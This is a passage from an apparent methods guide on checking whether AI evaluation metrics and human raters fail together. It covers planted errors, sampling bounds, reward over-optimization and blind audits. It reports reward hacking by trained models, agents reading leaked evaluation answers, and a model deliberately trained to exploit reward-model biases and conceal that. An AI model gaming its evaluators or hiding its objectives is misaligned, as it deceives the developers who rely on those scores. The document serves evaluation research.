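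The test also needs correct outputs, because a signal could catch every error by rejecting everything. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a clean copy of each scientific paper alongside three copies with planted errors, only a few in each to keep them realistic. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write tests for 619 software issues, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches that official tests had sorted into correct and incorrect. The agent whose tests rejected the most incorrect patches (88.57%) accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones.

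Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones because they often clash with the surrounding text, whereas a model that misunderstands something tends to stay consistent with its mistake. Developers also plant the errors they can think of, which are the ones they are most likely to have guarded against. And training has already removed many of the errors that people and metrics notice, so the natural errors that remain are hard to notice.

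In Venkat and Anjali's database system, checks that relied on an LLM judge withheld 70% to 90% of planted errors, but the overall confidence score withheld only 43.7% of wrong answers that arose naturally. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is too large to ignore. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) planted errors in a simulated scientific literature, where a combination of checks caught 81% of them, including every error of unit or scale. Most of the errors the checks missed were plausible values.

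The remedy is to add natural errors. *OptArgus* (2026) did this for AI systems that turn word problems into mathematical models, using expert labels for 6,292 outputs from 13 AI models. Lu and colleagues likewise took their incorrect patches from coding agents' real attempts. Natural errors take more work to use because someone has to find them first.

Developers should repeat this step whenever the metric changes. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) found in *ACES* that new versions of metrics didn't always improve on the old ones.

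### 4. Check a random sample of outputs that both signals approved

The most direct test is for the developer to take a random sample of outputs that passed both the automatic metric and the human raters, and have it checked by an outside source, such as experts with no time limit. Of the seven tests, only this one estimates how many wrong outputs pass both signals in normal use.

Suppose the checkers find no errors in n outputs. If a share p of all jointly approved outputs is wrong, the chance of drawing n correct ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the largest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. The table gives this 95% upper bound for samples with no errors or a few.

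| Errors found | 100 checked | 300 checked | 1,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

Small samples are weak evidence. In Venkat and Anjali's study, two annotators checked ten answers and agreed with the model's labels on all of them. That result is still compatible with a disagreement rate of 26%, and the researchers call it a pilot.

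Checking even 100 of the outputs that both signals approved can show roughly how many are wrong, which no amount of agreement data can do. In the earlier example with 2,000 outputs, both signals approved 930, and the developer couldn't tell whether 22 or 120 of those were wrong. A random sample of 100 from the 930 would contain about 2 errors in the first case and 13 in the second.

If each check takes an expert 20 minutes, 300 checks take 100 hours. The 1% bound from a clean sample of 300 also holds only if the checkers catch every error. If they miss one in five, the bound rises to about 1.25%. It applies only to outputs like those in the sample, so a clean result for news articles is weak evidence about medical ones.

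### 5. Optimize against the metric and recheck the winners

A shortcut that is rare in ordinary outputs becomes common when a developer selects for high scores. The simplest method, best-of-n, is to generate many outputs for each prompt and keep the one with the highest metric score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens next. The researchers treated one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges, then trained smaller "proxy" models to imitate it. As they selected harder for a high proxy score, the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve

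R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's ordinary ones (the square root of the KL divergence), α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Choosing the best of 64 outputs moves a little over twice as far as choosing the best of 4, so a test with only a few candidates per prompt may not reach the peak.

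*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study didn't find a law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. A developer therefore can't look up how much optimization is safe.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal model on a proxy reward and tested it on 320 questions. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, while answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so much of the drop may have come from refusals to commit to an answer, which a reader would notice more easily than a confident mistake.

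In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer rewrote a prompt so that every answer began with a stock introduction full of keywords that the judge scored highly. The judge had agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. In some early runs, AI agents also found previous evaluation results on the same computer and read the answers. An outside check should therefore use cases that played no part in tuning and that the system can't access.

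None of these studies tested whether the winning outputs also fooled people, and the 2022 study had no human judges. To test for a shared failure, a developer needs both ordinary raters and experts with no time limit to judge the same winning outputs. If the metric and the ordinary raters' scores rise while the experts' scores fall, the shortcut is inflating both.

Retraining the metric on fresh human feedback is a common response to over-optimization. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the problem, but each round helps less than the one before. Retraining won't help with a shortcut that the people giving the feedback also rate highly.

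Generating the candidates takes little effort compared with the expert checks. This step tends to find whatever is easiest to exploit, which may be a trick that no ordinary system would use. It can also miss shortcuts that the model being tested can't use.

### 6. Search for unknown cues automatically

The first five steps work best when someone already suspects a shortcut. Even well-known shortcuts are hard to remove. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still favoured length, sycophancy and overconfidence. It also found less familiar biases related to particular models' styles and the order of answers. Two methods from 2026 look for cues that nobody has listed in advance.

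In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read unlabelled examples and propose surface patterns as small programs, such as one that checks whether a text contains the word "never". They ran each program on thousands of examples and kept the patterns that correlated with a particular label in each half of the data. Then they removed the pattern from some texts without changing the meaning and tested whether the classifier's prediction changed.

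The editing stage matters because a pattern can correlate with a label for legitimate reasons, without being a shortcut, as words like "wonderful" do with positive film reviews. The method found ten such words in each of two sets of reviews. It had enough data to test 13 of the 20 by editing, and by that test's measure, the classifier didn't depend on any of the 13. In a logic task with known shortcuts, by contrast, the classifier BERT relied on nine of ten patterns.

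Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with preferred and rejected answers. Preferences were correlated with section headings in factual questions and with an opening line that sounds like a teacher in mathematics. In safety questions, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds of one label by 161. They didn't run the editing stage on this data, so the results show patterns in the benchmark, not what any reward model relies on. An apologetic refusal may also be the right answer to a dangerous request.

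UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can detect. It could count headings, but it would probably miss an answer that subtly flatters the user.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes cues in ordinary language instead, which allows for subtler ones. It trains a model to read two answers and explain why a reward model scored one higher. To test an explanation, another model adds the suspected cue to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

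From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six possible shortcuts in one reward model:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's own details back
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- more forceful wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The last shortcut is easy to overlook because stating uncertainty normally makes an answer more honest. In the paper's example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated AI model. One answer is "around 70%", and the other adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the question. Training the reward model against these shortcuts raised its score on a test of resistance to such tricks from 70.2 to 78.7, while the same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2.

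Many explanations failed the test. Against one reward model, 48% of the best version's explanations passed in both directions, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. A rewrite can also change more than the intended feature, so someone should read a sample of the edits.

Each method examines a single signal, but the edited pairs can also reveal failures that the two signals share. A developer can show raters an original answer and a version edited to add only padding or an invented confidence figure. The edit doesn't improve the answer, so if the raters and the metric both prefer the edited version, both are wrong. The search takes little work, and a few hundred human comparisons will cover several cues.

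### 7. Commission a blind audit

In a blind audit, investigators look for a problem without knowing what it is. If the organizers planted the problem, they also learn how well the investigators can find it.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether teams could find a flaw deliberately trained into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these biases and for hiding that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned to please reward models in general. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it.

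| Team | Access | Total hours of work | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Conversation with the model, and training data | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation only | More than 70 | No |

The successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining text they received. Teams 1 and 2 used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. Team 3 got the model to reveal phrases such as "reward model" and planned to search the data for them, but found the documents slightly sooner through a lucky search for a fictional person's name. Team 4 identified less than 15% of the odd behaviours.

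Access to the data therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, though four teams of different sizes are too few to show how much. The audit was unrealistically easy because the training data contained documents that spelled out the problem, whereas real shortcuts usually come from thousands of small preferences. But the model had also been trained to hide its flaws, which most models aren't, and that made the audit harder.

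Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model that other researchers can use. Simple questioning failed to reveal the model's objective, but one internal feature was active when it exploited the biases. The study didn't include a competition between teams, so it is unclear whether auditors would have recognized what that feature meant.

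A developer can run a small test of whether an audit would catch a shortcut that fools both the metric and the raters. One colleague secretly builds a system with a shortcut that raises both sets of scores. Others receive the outputs, the scores and the training data, and have two days to find it. If they fail, a clean audit of the real system is weak evidence that it has no such shortcut. Even if they find it, they may still miss a different kind of shortcut.

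### Two cheaper methods that miss shared failures

Instead of using expert checks, a developer might try to estimate the number of missed errors from the overlap between the two signals. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch another batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, they probably marked about a tenth of all the fish.

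The estimated total number of errors is the number the metric caught times the number the raters caught, divided by the number both caught. Suppose there are 1,000 errors and each signal catches 800. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both catch the same 720. The estimated total is then 800 × 800 / 720, or 889. Together the two signals caught 880 different errors, so the developer concludes that the signals missed only 9, when they actually missed 120.

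| Correlation | Caught by both | Estimated total | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 680 | 941 | 21 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 720 | 889 | 9 | 120 |
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 200 |

The estimate gets more reassuring as the real problem gets worse. Biologists have the same difficulty estimating a fish population when some fish are too wary to enter any trap.

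Another method uses a small set of human labels to correct the metric. In *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023) estimate how often the metric makes each kind of mistake on outputs that people have also judged, then adjust its ratings on a much larger set.

Suppose the metric scores system A higher in 80% of the pairs where people prefer A's output, and in 30% of the pairs where they prefer system B's. On 10,000 new pairs, it scores A higher 55% of the time. If p is the share of new pairs in which people would prefer A, then 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.55, so p is 0.5 and people would prefer each system equally often. The full method also allows for ties and for uncertainty about the error rates.

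This correction works well for mistakes that only the metric makes. Like the method of Gao, Sicilia and Shi, it leaves in place the mistakes that people share with the metric, because it counts them as agreement. Deriu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat human ratings as the truth.

The procedure reached similar conclusions to a full human evaluation with about 40% of the usual human labels. Without any metric, it needed about 43%, so most of the reduction came from stopping label collection once one system was clearly better.

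The same arithmetic could correct for shared mistakes if the labels in the small set came from an outside check. The developer could then pay for experts with the money saved on ordinary ratings.

### A plan for one summarization evaluation

Suppose a news site wants to publish AI summaries without an editor's review whenever an LLM judge and a crowd worker both approve them. The site will accept an error in at most 2% of published summaries. In a trial on 2,000 articles, the judge and the worker both approve 1,500 summaries. As an outside check, an editor compares every claim with the article and looks for important omissions, which takes 20 minutes per summary. Editors and developers cost $60 an hour, and a crowd rating costs $1.

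| Step | Work | Cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the inputs | Half a day reading the judge's input and the raters' screen | $240 | The judge receives only the start of long articles |
| 2. Trivial systems | Four systems on 50 articles, 200 ratings | $200 | Both signals approve summaries of the wrong article |
| 3. Planted errors | 200 summaries, each with and without an error, 400 ratings | $1,400 | Both approve far more errors than independence predicts |
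| 4. Random sample | Editors check 300 of the 1,500 | $6,000 | Two or more errors |
| 5. Optimization | Judge's favourite of 1, 4 and 64 summaries for 50 articles; editors and raters assess all 150 | $3,150 | Raters' approval rises while editors find more errors |
| 6. Automatic search | Five suspected cues, 40 edited pairs each | $200 | Raters and judge both prefer edits that add nothing |
| 7. Blind audit | Two people for two days | $1,920 | They miss the planted shortcut |

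The total is $13,110. The first two steps cost $440 and may reveal problems serious enough to fix before paying for the rest. When comparing summaries, the site should also adjust for length or keep it fixed, so that a preference for longer text doesn't hide other differences.

If the site can take only one more step, it should choose the random sample, since the decision depends on the error rate that sample estimates. With 300 checks, the summaries pass only if editors find at most one error. One error gives an upper bound of 1.6%, and two give 2.1%, which is over the site's limit. Even if the true error rate were 1%, well within that limit, the summaries would fail about four times in five. With 1,000 checks, the site could allow up to 12 errors, and the same summaries would pass about four times in five, but the editors' time would cost $20,000 and the site would need to check two-thirds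 of the trial.

Suppose the editors find nine errors in the 300, and six are quotations attributed to the wrong person. The site can plant more errors of that kind to see which signal misses them, then ask crowd workers to check every quotation against the article. To test this fix, the site will need new summaries and a new random sample, because it designed the fix around the errors in the old one.
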